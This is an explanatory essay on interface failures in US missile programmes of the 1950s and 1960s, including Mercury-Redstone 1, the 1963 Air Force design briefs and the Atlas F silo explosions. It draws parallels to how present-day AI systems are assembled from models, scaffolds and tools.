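# Interface failures in missiles and AI systems, and the case for analysing the safety of the whole system

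## How missiles and AI systems are divided into parts, and what an interface is

System safety is the engineering discipline of finding and controlling the hazards of a whole system, from design to disposal. A hazard here means a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. The discipline developed in the United States around 1960, among engineers working on the Air Force's long-range ballistic missiles. Many firms built those missiles, and the engineers came to suspect that a good share of the accidents began where one firm's work met another's.

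The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson gives a well-known account of the Atlas and Titan missile programs in *An Introduction to System Safety*. When contractors were developing the missiles in the 1950s, safety was nobody's specific job. Each designer was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and as a result "many interface problems went unnoticed until it was too late." The losses she has in mind include four Atlas F missiles that blew up in their silos. Leveson was writing decades later, when the lesson may have looked clearer than it did to the people involved, so the documents of the time matter. Companies now assemble AI systems from a trained model, the software around it and a collection of outside programs, often from different makers, and these parts also have to fit together.

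### How the Air Force bought its missiles

The Air Force normally bought a complicated weapon by signing a contract with one firm, the prime contractor, which took charge of the whole design and hired other firms for the parts it did not make. Boeing built the B-52 bomber this way.

Convair, a San Diego aircraft company, was the natural prime contractor for Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, because it had worked on the design since 1946. General Bernard Schriever, who took command of the programme in August 1954, did not want Convair in that role. Johnson explains in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (2002) that Schriever thought the company was holding on to work in which it had little experience, such as guidance and electronics. He chose associate contractors instead, which are firms that each hold their own contract with the Air Force for one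 part of a missile system. Schriever recalled in *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program* (1958) that the effort began with two major contractors, Convair and the engine maker North American Aviation. The Air Force then brought in alternates for the airframe, engines, guidance and nose cone.

With no prime contractor to make the parts fit together, the Air Force gave that job to the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, which two former Hughes Aircraft engineers had founded in 1953. Its role was called "systems engineering and technical direction". It studied the design as a whole, prepared specifications and told the associate contractors what to change. Its early work on the nose cone shows why the parts could not be designed one at a time. The company's engineers found that a blunter shape would cut the weight of the nose from about 7,000 pounds to 3,500. A lighter nose needs a smaller rocket,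 so the launch vehicle shrank from 460,000 pounds to 240,000, and from five engines to three.

By October 1956 the Air Force and Ramo-Wooldridge had agreed in writing what systems engineering was. The agreement listed three functions, and the first in Johnson's list is the solution of "interface problems among all weapon system subsystems". If Johnson kept the original wording, missile engineers were already using the word "interface" and working on interface problems years before the silo explosions. Leveson's version therefore needs a qualification, because somebody did have the job of looking at interfaces in the 1950s. But the stated purpose was to keep the subsystems compatible in engineering and in schedule, and the three functions do not mention accidents.

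The associate contractors disliked the arrangement. Convair and others refused for a time to put Ramo-Wooldridge on the distribution list for documents it needed. Witze reported in *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) that firms were reluctant to share what they knew with a company that might soon compete with them. The Air Force tried to reassure them by barring Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware, and in late 1958 the division that did the missile work, Space Technology Laboratories, became a separate subsidiary. Witze also quotes a 1961 House committee report that called the systems engineer a "technical judge or arbitrator". The report said such a firm was necessary because each contractor proposed changes to its own advantage, and each change upset the engineering, schedules and performance of the others.

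Ramo-Wooldridge could issue binding technical directives, but its staff often preferred to persuade contractors in meetings and on visits. Many design changes were therefore never recorded in the contracts. When Air Force procurement officers began negotiating, they found that the contractors' actual designs did not match the official directives.

A further title needs care. An integrating contractor is the firm that has to fit the associate contractors' work, or their analyses, together. On Atlas, Convair was the integration contractor for the missile itself while Ramo-Wooldridge directed the engineering, so even the job of joining the parts had a boundary running through it. (Boeing later had the assembly and testing of the Minuteman missile.)

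### Concurrency

To save time, Schriever also overlapped the stages of his programme, a practice he called concurrency. He wrote in the Air University Quarterly Review (1957) that study, development, testing, production and entry into service usually followed one another, and that going from an idea to a working weapon took about seven years. *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* (Butz, 1964) describes how contractors designed and tested most of a missile's subsystems at the same time, and how each subsystem had to be ready for a test flight on a fixed date, sometimes years ahead. The same applied to the crews, the bases and the aerospace ground equipment (AGE), which handles, tests, fuels, monitors and launches a missile.

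A designer who works this way relies on the specifications for other people's parts, because their hardware does not exist yet. If a part then differs from its specification, other parts may have to change too. Butz gives the example of a turbopump, the machine that forces propellant into a rocket engine. If it vibrated more than the specification allowed, the engine, the structure, many kinds of auxiliary equipment and even the nuclear warhead might need major changes. Late changes had been easier for aircraft builders. Before the Second World War, Air Force engineers would typically fit electronics and guns to a finished prototype and then redesign the aircraft based on what they learned. In the missile programme, the factory tooling and launch bases were already being built. Johnson describes contractors throwing out tooling and the Air Force rebuilding bases.

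Schriever's planners expected surprises when the parts were put together. They planned to test components first, then assemblies, then the missile in "captive" firings, where it was held down, and finally in flight. In practice, testing did not always follow this order. *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), looked mainly at Thor, a shorter-range missile built by the same organisation. It found that the programme had tried to fly Thor, "with unfavorable results", more than a year before it captive-tested an assembled missile.

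Still, concurrency did what Schriever wanted. The first Atlas squadron was operational in little more than five years, while the scientists who had recommended the programme had expected six to eight. This proves that the method was fast, but Butz goes further and counts it as proof that the method was sound.

### Interfaces and how they multiply

An interface is the boundary where two separately designed parts exchange force, fluid, power, signals, data or responsibility. Separate design matters because each team usually has only a document that describes the other team's part. If a single team draws both sides of a joint, such as one inside an engine, it can check one drawing against the other.

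| Kind of interface | What crosses it | Example in a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Force, vibration, physical fit | A turbopump shakes the frame that holds it |
| Fluid | Propellant, gas, coolant | Liquid oxygen flows through a hose from a ground tank |
| Electrical | Power, signals, a connection to ground | A battery feeds the guidance computer |
| Timing | The order of events and the gaps between them | A cable has to stay connected until a valve has closed |
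| Data | Measurements and commands with an agreed meaning | A guidance computer sends steering commands to the autopilot |
| Procedure | Steps that one group writes and another carries out | A launch crew follows the engine maker's checklist |
| Responsibility | The duty to check, decide or repair | One firm delivers a cable and another has to test it |

Interfaces can multiply much faster than parts. Each of n parts can meet n − 1 others, and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so n parts can have up to n(n − 1)/2 interfaces. Two contractors can have one interface between them, and seven can have 21. The Air University Quarterly Review article gives seventeen major system contractors for 1957, which could have 136 interfaces.

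These numbers are upper limits on the number of pairs that share an interface, because the seventeen contractors were spread over three missiles and many parts of a missile never touch. But one pair can share several interfaces. For example, a fuel tank and an engine exchange force through their mountings, propellant through a pipe and signals through a cable. The formula also helps to explain the appeal of a central systems engineer. If seven contractors deal only with Ramo-Wooldridge, seven lines of communication replace 21, although the missile still has as many joints as before.

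### Mercury-Redstone 1

On 21 November 1960 NASA tried to launch Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed test of the rocket and capsule it was preparing for its first astronauts. The engine lit on schedule, but it stopped after the rocket had risen four or five inches at most, and the rocket settled back on its fins. Then the escape tower, a small rocket on top of the capsule meant to pull it clear in an emergency, shot up to 4,000 feet and left the capsule behind. Three seconds later the capsule began to release its parachutes, which fell beside the rocket.

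NASA's *MR-1*, part of the agency's history of Project Mercury, takes its explanation from a memo that the NASA official George Low wrote two days after the attempt. A plug in the rocket's tail connected it to equipment on the ground. The plug had two prongs, designed so that one would come out about half an inch before the other as the rocket rose. If one prong was out while the other was still in, and the rocket had lost its connection to electrical ground, a relay in the rocket could close and send the signal for a normal engine cutoff. The relay needed a little time to close, and on earlier Redstone missiles the second prong had apparently come out before it could. The Mercury version had a longer tank and weighed more, so it left the pad more slowly. Its prongs disconnected 21 milliseconds apart, which was apparently just long enough for the relay to close.

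The prongs parted in the order their designers had chosen, but the interval between them was longer. A rocket that starts from rest with constant acceleration a reaches height h after a time √(2h/a). The time it takes to pass between two fixed heights is therefore proportional to 1/√a, and a rocket with half the acceleration takes about 1.4 times as long. The heavier rocket accelerated more slowly, which was enough to create the problem without any change to the plug or the relay.

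The cutoff signal then crossed another interface, from the rocket to the capsule. In a normal flight, the signal would have come after about 140 seconds, when the rocket was no longer needed and the capsule was supposed to shed its escape tower. This time the capsule was still on the launch pad. Low reported that it had gone through the normal sequence for the signal it received.

Pre-launch checks could not have caught the relay problem, because the effect appears only when the rocket is not grounded, and it was grounded during checkout. Low wrote in his memo that the explanation came from engineers at Cape Canaveral and that their colleagues in Huntsville, who were responsible for the rocket, had not yet confirmed it, but the repairs fit the explanation. By mid-December NASA had added a ground cable long enough to stay connected until every plug was out. It had also changed the rocket's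 circuits so that no cutoff signal could reach the capsule in the first 130 seconds. A repeat flight on 19 December succeeded. The later NASA summary attributes the problem to "premature disconnection of power and control connectors from ground equipment", which is reasonable but omits the role of the extra weight.

### Failures, faults and accidents

A component failure occurs when a part does not do what its own specification requires, as when a vacuum tube burns out early. An interface fault is a mismatch between what one part delivers and what the designers of the other part assumed it would receive. Johnson gives the example of an engineer who changes a power supply from 5 volts to 7. The new supply may meet its new specification, but everything that draws power from it has to change as well, and a radio that somebody forgot to change will receive the wrong voltage.

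An interaction accident is a loss caused by the combined behaviour of parts, and it can happen even when no part has failed. Mercury-Redstone 1 was one, according to Low. An interface fault led to it. Unlike an interaction accident, which is an event, an interface fault is a condition that can exist in a design for years without causing harm.

The launch also provides a good example of a hazard. That evening the rocket stood on its pad with a parachute hanging from the capsule and a live self-destruct system that nobody could disarm until its battery ran down the next morning. A strong wind could have blown the rocket over. This was a hazard even though the weather stayed calm and there was no further loss.

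Safety and reliability differ in the same way. Reliability is the probability that a part will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from losses, and is a property of the whole system. Leveson points out that an engineer can measure the reliability of a valve on its own, but that calling the valve "safe" is meaningless without knowing what it connects to. The two aims can even conflict. A tank with thicker walls is more reliable because it bursts less often, but if it does burst, the higher pressure may cause more damage. Conversely, shutting a system down may prevent an accident while making the system less reliable.

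Ramo-Wooldridge's arithmetic shows how easily a reliability calculation can omit interfaces. The company wanted missiles to succeed in 90 percent of test flights under ideal conditions, and calculated that each subsystem could then fail only 2 to 3 percent of the time. It presumably multiplied the subsystems' success rates. Four subsystems that each work 97.5 percent of the time, independently of one another, will all work at once about 90 percent of the time (0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90). This calculation includes every subsystem but leaves out the interfaces between them. The company's engineers knew it was incomplete, and they reserved flight tests partly for observing how subsystems affected each other.

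Component failures were a major problem in missiles. By 1955, according to Johnson, test organisations were tracing two-thirds of rocket failures to electronic components such as tubes, wires and relays, and about 20 percent to mechanical problems, mostly hydraulic leaks. Of thirteen later failures in the Atlas D test series, five were random part failures, four were personnel errors, two were engine problems and two were design flaws. Anyone who thinks interfaces explain most missile failures has to account for these figures. But a tally by type of part has no obvious category for an interface fault, so a clerk could reasonably have recorded Mercury-Redstone 1 as a relay failure.

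Engineers can look for such problems in advance with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes joined by AND and OR. A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe control actions, including those of parts that have not failed. An analyst using STPA on Mercury-Redstone 1 would ask when an engine cutoff command is dangerous, and would soon identify the period just after lift-off.

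### The parts of an AI system

The central part of a present-day AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers, fixed in training, that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. A laboratory such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains it. The model needs serving software to run it. This software loads the numbers onto chips, divides the chips' time among many users, picks each new fragment of text from the model's predictions and sends the result back. Laboratories usually write serving software for their own models. Cloud companies also serve models that other firms have trained, and anyone with enough hardware can run an openly published model on open-source serving software.

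The scaffold is the software around the model that builds its input, stores its memory and carries out its requests. A tool is a program or service that the model can call through its scaffold, such as a search engine, a database or a mailbox. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The scaffold combines the request with standing instructions and a few of the project's files, and passes the text to the serving software. The model's output comes back as text containing a request to run the project's tests. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the tests and adds the results to the model's next input. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. A model that pursues a goal through such a loop is an agent, and it may hand parts of the job to other agents, each with its own scaffold and perhaps its own developer.

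The division of work between organisations varies. A laboratory may make the model, the serving software and the scaffold for its own product, and get only some of the tools from outside. A bank that wants an assistant for its staff is more likely to rent a model, write or buy a scaffold, and connect tools from several suppliers. The bank is then the nearest thing to an integrating contractor, but it has less authority than Ramo-Wooldridge, which could issue binding directives to the associate contractors. The bank cannot tell the laboratory how to train its model, and the laboratory may retire that model on its own timetable. The interfaces that matter most in such a system are those of data, timing, procedure and responsibility, while mechanical and fluid interfaces hardly matter. Component failure is also harder to identify than it was for a relay, because no specification lists the right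 output of a model for every input. If a model misreads a tool's reply, the model may have failed, or the scaffold may have passed on the reply in a form unlike anything in the model's training, and there may be no document that establishes which of them was at fault.

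## What Air Force missile safety officials reported from 1959 to 1963

In a December 1959 article, General Schriever, who had built up the missile programme, reported an excellent safety record and wrote that his organisation had solved problems as they arose. His favourable account is some evidence against the view that accidents at interfaces were already common in the 1950s.

But Schriever was not a neutral judge, and when he wrote, Atlas had only just entered service and the four Atlas F silo explosions had not yet happened. A missile with a good record can also still have interface faults that nothing has triggered, as the Redstone's tail plug would show a year later. Solving problems as they arise suits flight tests, where engineers can lose a missile, study the wreckage and change the next one. It is much less suitable at an operational base, where a crew works beside a fuelled missile.

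### Porch and the ground equipment

Three years later the Air Force's safety officials had a stricter aim. Porch (1962), in *Missile Safety*, wrote that they had to identify malfunctions and prevent them "before they occur even once." Harriett Porch worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, and prepared the paper with the head of the information section at the Air Force's safety office. It was a short article for a monthly publication of the National Aerospace Education Council, so it is a good guide to what the safety office wanted the public to know. Its technical details are less reliable. RAND's catalogue places it in a series that did not require rigorous peer review, and at least one number is wrong. Porch gives minus 430 degrees as the temperature above which liquid oxygen turns to vapour, but at normal pressure it boils at about minus 297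 degrees Fahrenheit.

The Air Force at first handled missile safety as part of flight safety. According to Porch, this stopped being enough once large missiles such as Thor and Atlas became operational. A pilot can often make up for a fault and bring the aircraft home for repair, but the failure of one small component can destroy a missile. A missile may also stand ready for a long time, and then every component has to work at the first attempt. The Air Force therefore put missile, flight, ground and nuclear safety under a single office, led by Major General Perry Griffith, with Colonel George Buck as director of missile safety. The argument for this change concerns component failures rather than misunderstandings between contractors.

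Porch's best-known figure, which comes from Colonel Buck, is that aerospace ground equipment accounted for nearly 85 percent of a missile operation and nearly that much of its cost. She wrote that most missile accidents originated in this equipment because people mostly worked with it.

Porch attributes the majority of accidents starting in ground equipment to exposure, since 85 percent of the work involves that equipment. If every hour of work is equally dangerous, 85 percent of the accidents should start there even if nothing is wrong with any interface. Porch claims only a majority. If the true share were a hypothetical 60 percent, ground equipment would have 0.60/0.85 ≈ 0.71 units of accidents for each unit of work, and everything else would have 0.40/0.15 ≈ 2.67, nearly four times as many. Work on ground equipment would then be safer than the rest. Porch gives no total number of accidents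 and no exact share, and "85 percent of the operation" may not mean 85 percent of the hours. Her figures therefore don't show whether accidents were more likely because the ground equipment and the missile came from different designers and had to fit together.

A second difficulty is that an accident that starts in the ground equipment may have nothing to do with the missile. For example, a hose can burst because somebody made it badly. To learn whether interfaces caused the accidents, we need to know why each one happened as well as where it started.

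Porch gives one good example of how closely the parts of a missile base depended on each other. A transporter broke down while carrying a missile to its site. Nobody was hurt and the repair took about three hours, but the delay affected the base's maintenance and operations for the next eight days.

### The design briefs of 1963

The US Air Force published some causes in 1963, in a booklet of 41 short "design briefs" that its Missile Safety Division compiled. Each brief has a subject, a discussion of what had gone wrong or might go wrong, and a comment on how to design against it. The division rarely identified the missile, the date or the contractor.

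According to the introduction, the division thought the booklet necessary because Air Force and industry agencies had heard repeatedly that missile designers were not exchanging enough information about their failures. Fast-changing technology and the large number of companies involved had hampered several attempts to set up a system for this. The distribution list includes twenty copies for each of twenty Air Force offices that dealt with contractors' plants, including those of Boeing, Douglas, Martin and several divisions of General Dynamics and North American. There was therefore a real problem at the boundaries between firms, but it was not necessarily an interface fault, because two firms that never exchange a part can still each make the same mistake.

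Brief 63-M-3 describes an accident on the ground caused by a fault within one component. A connector on a high-pressure hose broke at one of the early missile sites. The metal contained too much sulphur, which the manufacturer had added to make it easier to machine. The investigators also suspected that the designer had not calculated all the stresses. The designer seems to have assumed that the lengthwise stress would set the limit, when the hoop stress, which acts around the circumference, was more critical. In a thin-walled closed cylinder, the hoop stress is twice the lengthwise stress. A pressure test of this connector alone could have exposed the weakness.

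63-M-2 describes valves at missile sites that kept failing to open or close properly. Engineers first blamed the valves, then found that welders were warping the valve seats when they joined the valves to the pipes, because the seats were very close to the weld and got too hot. The division recommended written cautions for the installers, partly to stop people from passing "unfair judgment on the valve manufacturer." The failures came from a mismatch between the heat of the installers' welding and the heat the valves could take, though the first diagnosis would have classed them as component failures.

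### A reliable subsystem behind six connectors

63-E-4 contains the booklet's clearest statement about interfaces. Engineers had designed a missile subsystem to be extremely reliable. When they connected it to the rest of the missile, they ran its control and power lines through cables shared with other subsystems and through several electrical plugs in series. Inside the plugs, firing lines were on adjacent pins. The US Air Force reported that these interfaces had reduced the subsystem's reliability by more than a factor of ten.

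The division presumably meant that the probability of failure had risen more than tenfold. Dividing a reliability of 0.999 by ten would give about 0.1, and engineers would have noticed a subsystem that failed nine times out of ten without reading about it in a safety booklet.

The division gave no underlying figures, but invented ones show how easily this can happen. Let the subsystem fail with probability p, and let it receive power through n connectors in series, each of which fails with probability q. If the failures are independent, the whole chain works with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ. Take p = 0.001, q = 0.002 and n = 6. Then the probability of failure is

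1 − 0.999 × 0.998⁶ ≈ 0.013.

The subsystem on its own fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the connected subsystem fails about 13 times. For small probabilities, the sum p + nq gives almost the same answer, with the connectors contributing 0.012 of the 0.013. Making the subsystem perfect would therefore reduce the failure probability only to about 0.012, while removing three of the connectors without improving the subsystem would reduce it to about 0.007.

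Another brief, 63-M-5, states that an item must pass 3,024 tests in a row to demonstrate a reliability of 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. An item with reliability R passes n tests in a row with probability Rⁿ, so n must be large enough to bring 0.999ⁿ down to 0.05. This gives about 2,995, slightly fewer than the Air Force's figure. A contractor could run thousands of successful tests with a dependable laboratory power supply and still learn nothing about the six connectors in the missile.

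The interface fault in this example is a false assumption about what the connectors deliver, although a broken connector is also, in a sense, a component failure. The subsystem's designers arrived at their high reliability figure as if power and commands would always reach it, but the missile's wiring delivered them less dependably. The division wrote that engineers who want a very reliable subsystem should also "concern themselves with the reliability of interfaces."

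The series calculation covers only the failure to act when commanded. A short circuit between adjacent firing pins could cause the opposite failure by sending a firing signal that nobody had ordered. In 63-E-12 the division reported that several missiles and aircraft had signal and power wires in the same bundles, and that shorted pins in their common connectors had caused malfunctions. The shorts came from careless handling, moisture, failed insulation or poor manufacture. The shared connectors allowed these small failures to affect other equipment.

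### The cruise missile, the lift and the silo door

In 63-E-8 the US Air Force described the loss of a cruise missile. When one device, "component A", switched on during flight, it also set off "component B", and the missile was destroyed. Later analysis pointed to a leakage current through the missile's electrical grounds. A hidden resistance lay between a ground contact and the actual ground, so current that should have gone straight to ground energised B instead.

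Current divides between the available paths, and more of it flows through the path with lower resistance. Suppose that A's own ground contact has a resistance of 0.01 ohm, and that a detour through B to another ground contact has a resistance of 10 ohms. (These values are invented, and the real circuit may have been different.) Only about a thousandth of the current takes the detour, which is probably harmless. But if the resistance at A's contact rises to 10 ohms, half of the current goes through B. Engineers corrected the design by using a common ground.

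B apparently worked as intended when it received current. Bench-testing A and B separately would not have revealed the problem, because the dangerous path existed only in the assembled missile. Mercury-Redstone 1 also needed a faulty connection to ground before its relay could close. The cruise missile was in flight, so this interface fault occurred far from the ground equipment that accounted for most of Porch's accidents.

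The division described a similar danger in 63-E-3, this time before it had caused a loss. A short circuit in any one of several connectors could have activated a component, again called B, which would have led to a major accident. The remedy was to move the power source into component A. A short in the cable between A and B would no longer be disastrous, presumably because the cable would carry no power until A switched it on.

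Brief 63-M-19 concerns a missile that stood in a silo and had to be raised before launch. Nothing prevented the lift from rising while the silo door was closed, so operating it by accident could crush the missile against the door. The division described this hazard but did not report that such an accident had happened, so the case does not belong in a list of lost missiles.

The lift and the door could both have met their specifications, but there was no signal from one to the other. The Air Force had the system redesigned with an interlock, a device that blocks one operation until another is complete, so that the lift could not move under a closed door. It also added interlocks to other systems where a malfunction could damage the missile or injure someone.

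### Asphalt, oxygen and fuel

Some of the most dangerous interfaces were unintended. Porch describes missile launch sites paved with asphalt, which was a suitable material until liquid oxygen came into use as a main oxidizer, the substance that lets the fuel burn. Liquid oxygen spilled on asphalt would combine with the oil to form an explosive gel so sensitive that a man who scuffed his shoe on it might lose a leg. Porch adds that the Air Force discovered the hazard early and had to repave very few areas with concrete.

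In US Air Force brief 63-C-2, the division reported that builders had used asphalt in the areas for transferring liquid oxygen and had sealed concrete joints with another incompatible material. Investigators suspected that a third incompatible material, in a shaft for venting oxygen gas, had contributed to an explosion and fire that put a missile silo out of operation. 63-C-2 does not attribute that explosion to asphalt, but builders had evidently made the mistake of using materials that were unsafe around oxygen more than once.

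The division attributed this to the facilities contractor's freedom to choose its own materials. A contractor could pick a sound paving material or sealant without knowing what would later flow over it. It recommended that the responsible design representatives personally decide which materials could be used. This recommendation addresses an interface of responsibility rather than the chemistry of asphalt.

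In 63-C-10, the division described a related problem with fuel lines. Fuel and oxidizer pipes ran through the same general area of a launch facility, so any leak created a strong possibility that the two liquids would mix into the same sort of gel. The division wanted the pipes on opposite sides of the facility. In 63-M-16, it described diesel generators that could drip fuel onto liquid oxygen equipment on the levels below, and recommended drip pans. A leaking pipe or generator is a component failure, but whether the leak leads to an explosion depends on what is next to it or underneath.

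Such cases are hard to find by checking specifications, because engineers write specifications for the connections they intend to make. No one intended a fuel pipe to exchange anything with an oxygen pipe, but a leak or a short circuit could still create an interface between them.

### Sorting the 41 briefs

The Air Force arranged its briefs by engineering specialty, with 19 mechanical, 12 electrical and 10 chemical. There was no heading for interfaces, and the subsystem with the unreliable connectors was listed under "electrical". The count below is this reference's own and sorts each brief by the problem described in its discussion, regardless of the remedy the division proposed.

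| Group | Rule | Briefs (all numbers begin with 63) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The trouble appears only when separately designed items, or an item and its site, come together | M-2, M-10, M-14, M-16, M-19, E-2, E-3, E-4, E-8, E-12, C-2, C-8, C-10 | 13 |
| Component | A test or inspection of one item or piping system, in its intended service, could have revealed the trouble | M-1, M-3, M-4, M-6, M-8, M-9, M-11, E-1, E-5, E-9, E-10, E-11, C-1, C-3, C-4, C-7, C-9 | 17 |
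| Other | The brief is mainly about crew safety, maintenance or design method | M-5, M-7, M-12, M-13, M-15, M-17, M-18, E-6, E-7, C-5, C-6 | 11 |

By this rule, just under a third of the briefs concern interfaces. A fault at an interface does not always count as an interface failure. In 63-E-5, a man tried to plug a connector into a 440-volt supply and was thrown about ten feet. The ridge and groove that should have stopped him from inserting it upside down were too shallow, and the soft metal had worn away. Although a connector joins two things, an inspector could have found this weakness by looking at the connector alone, so the brief goes under "component". So does 63-M-9, in which badly secured high-pressure pipes broke loose and thrashed about, and one tore large holes in a control trailer with people inside. An Air Force technical order set the maximum distance between pipe supports,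 and an inspector could have checked it with a tape measure.

Another reader could reasonably classify several briefs differently. Three of the thirteen counted as interface failures are doubtful. Valves that workers installed backwards (M-10) may be better described as an installation error. The radio energy that could set off explosive devices (E-2) has no stated source, and the propellant tanks that crews overfilled or underfilled (C-8) may just have had bad gauges. Three other briefs could arguably be added. They describe off-the-shelf valves whose gaskets did not suit very cold propellant (M-6), safety rails that crews left in place when they raised work platforms (M-17), and debris from broken filters that could travel into a missile's turbopump (C-7). Depending on these choices, the interface total is between 10 and 16, or roughly 24 to 39 percent.

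This is a share of briefs, not of accidents. The division chose problems that it thought designers should know about, and it probably passed over many parts that had just worn out, since designers have little to learn from those. The briefs also differ greatly in scope. One brief (M-1) covers "numerous" seal failures caused by cut rubber rings, while another covers the loss of a single cruise missile, so a count of accidents could look very different from a count of briefs.

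Severity may suggest the opposite, because the only three briefs that explicitly report the loss of a missile or a silo are all in the interface group. They describe the cruise missile with the hidden resistance, the silo with the incompatible material, and a missile destroyed when its fuel tank was overfilled. But the overfilled tank is one of the doubtful cases, investigators only suspected that the material caused the loss of the silo, and three losses are too few to support a general claim.

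Neither Porch nor the Missile Safety Division gives a percentage of accidents caused by interfaces, and the division did not claim that interfaces were the main cause. Its briefs do show that Air Force officials were describing specific interface faults by 1963, before system safety's founders wrote their accounts. Working out the percentage would require a list of accidents with a cause for each. The most promising source is a study by Peters and Hall, "Missile System Safety, an Evaluation of System Test Data" (1 March 1963), cited in Gordon's *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems* (1964). Gordon attributes the need for a comprehensive approach to safety to "costly missile mishap experience", which could cover the badly made hose connector as well as the silo door.

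## The four Atlas F silo explosions of 1963 and 1964

Four Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos in 1963 and 1964, three at Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico and one at Altus in Oklahoma. Air Force officers gave the US Senate a cause, or at least a probable one, for each explosion. AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *Accidents* lists their silos as the four operational Atlas F sites that explosions destroyed, and separates them from accidents that damaged a missile but left its site standing. Leveson's remark about unnoticed interface problems refers to these four losses, so their causes are a fair test of her account.

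The Senate Armed Services Committee published the officers' testimony in *Series of Explosions of Air Force's Atlas F Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1964), which runs to 136 pages with the classified material deleted. A subcommittee heard the testimony on 8 July and 14 August 1964. Lieutenant Colonel Miles Wiley gave the detailed briefings. He headed the missile systems branch at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the missiles. *LOX and RP-1* (Simpson, 2006), written for a veterans' newsletter, takes much of its account from this hearing. Its report of the investigating boards' findings is therefore third-hand, though it is specific about times and equipment.

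### Loading a missile that was not going to fly

The Atlas F burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. The missile stood in its silo with about 12,000 gallons of fuel already aboard, but the liquid oxygen would have boiled away, so it stayed in insulated tanks until the countdown. The crew then pumped 18,600 gallons of it into the missile, which could take eight to ten minutes. A lift raised the loaded missile and its launch platform, which together weighed over 550,000 pounds, more than 100 feet to the surface. The platform's pipes met the silo's fixed pipes at disconnects, couplings that separated as the platform rose. No one could add oxygen after that, so the crew had to launch the missile or lower it again fairly soon.

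In a propellant loading exercise, the crew rehearsed all of this except the launch. Technicians first removed the warhead and the explosive devices and locked the missile to its platform. The crew then loaded the oxygen, raised the missile, ran a simulated launch and flight, lowered the missile and drained the oxygen. They called the last stage the "abort sequence" even when everything had gone well, which confused Senator John Stennis at the hearing. SAC at first wanted ten exercises in a row on each missile, with the last two successful. It settled for two consecutive successes because ten exercises would have taken too long.

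In some ways the exercise was harder on the silo than a launch. A launch takes the fuel and oxygen away within minutes, but in an exercise the full missile came back underground, and the drain valve then normally stayed open for 45 minutes. The designers had provided for the missile's return. The *Atlas F Final Reliability Summary Report for OSTF-II* (1963), by TRW Space Technology Laboratories, which had grown out of Ramo-Wooldridge's missile division, describes emergency batteries used only in a "return-to-standby mission".

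### Walker site 1, 1 June 1963

The exercise was the first at site 1 since the contractor handed it over, shortly before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. It went well until the end. The crew lowered the missile, and the oxygen began to drain at about 18:05. Twelve minutes later the indicator for the drain valve moved from fully open to an intermediate position. It went back to normal before technicians could enter the silo, then moved again at 18:24. The technicians tried again, but the last door was hard to open because pressure had built up behind it. At about the same moment the crew saw sparks on a television monitor, and the fire alarm sounded. The crew called the technicians back and turned on the fog system, which sprays water. Power failed at 18:28 and the silo exploded. Nobody was hurt in this accident or the other three.

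The board named two possible causes without choosing between them. One was that hydrocarbons, such as oil, had contaminated the liquid oxygen. No rule at the time required anyone to test the oxygen at the site, and the Air Force added one afterwards. The other was that J-shaped bolts in the oxygen filter had broken. The board speculated that a loose filter element had moved and rubbed until friction started a fire. The broken bolts were physical evidence for this, but the explosion could also have broken them.

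A bolt that breaks in normal use is a component failure. Contaminated oxygen is harder to classify without knowing how the oil got in. It was a component failure if a supplier delivered oxygen that was dirtier than the contract allowed, but an interface failure if the contract allowed more oil than the silo's equipment could tolerate.

### Walker site 5, 13 February 1964

The accident at site 5 has the longest chain of causes. Kane (1999), one of the crew, wrote down what he remembered of it almost 35 years later in *579th SMS*. He was a junior airman whose duties included watching the silo on closed-circuit television. SAC inspectors were at the site for the fifth and last exercise of a formal readiness inspection.

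The countdown began at about 10:10. As the platform rose, Kane saw liquid pouring from it into the silo, and he told his commander. Simpson puts the spill at between 5 and 50 gallons. The missile reached the surface at 10:21, and a minute later the exercise counted as a success. The crew kept the missile there while they investigated, because if the liquid was fuel, it might have got into the oxygen pipes, and draining the missile through them could have set off an explosion. A team went to the top of the silo, found no sign of a leak and came back, and the inspectors left.

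At 10:31 the squadron commander ordered the "nonessential bus", a shared power line, switched off. An experienced crew that was evaluating Kane's had advised this. According to Kane, the aim was to cut power to electrical sockets in the silo that could spark and ignite the vapour. No emergency checklist covered the situation, and he recalled that "we were making some of the procedures up as we went along."

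The same bus powered the pumps that sent cooling water to the diesel generators. Kane and a crewmate had put on asbestos suits and were walking down the tunnel to the silo when the lights began to dim. They turned back, and the crewmate started the other generator. On the surface, a maintenance team was connecting equipment to control the pressure in the missile's tanks when liquid oxygen began to gush from the main fill line. The men ran. At about 11:00 the power went out and the silo exploded. (Kane noted that the control centre's clock had stopped at 11:10:22, so one of the two times is wrong or the clock was fast.)

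This is the sequence as the board reconstructed it:

| Step | What crossed from one subsystem to another | Was the connection intended? |
|---|---|---|
| The platform rises and spills fuel left in its pipes | Fuel, from the fuel system into the open silo | No |
| The commander has the bus switched off, and the cooling pumps stop | Loss of power, from the bus to the pumps | Yes |
| A diesel engine overheats | Loss of cooling water, from the pumps to the engine | Yes |
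| Fuel vapour meets the hot exhaust and ignites | Heat, from the engine to the spilled fuel | No |
| Fire burns wires in the logic set, the control electronics on level 3 | Heat, from the fire to the electronics | No |
| The missile's oxygen fill-and-drain valve opens | A false command, from the electronics to the valve | Yes, but for real commands |
| Oxygen feeds the fire | Liquid oxygen, from the missile into the silo | Only into a drain pipe |

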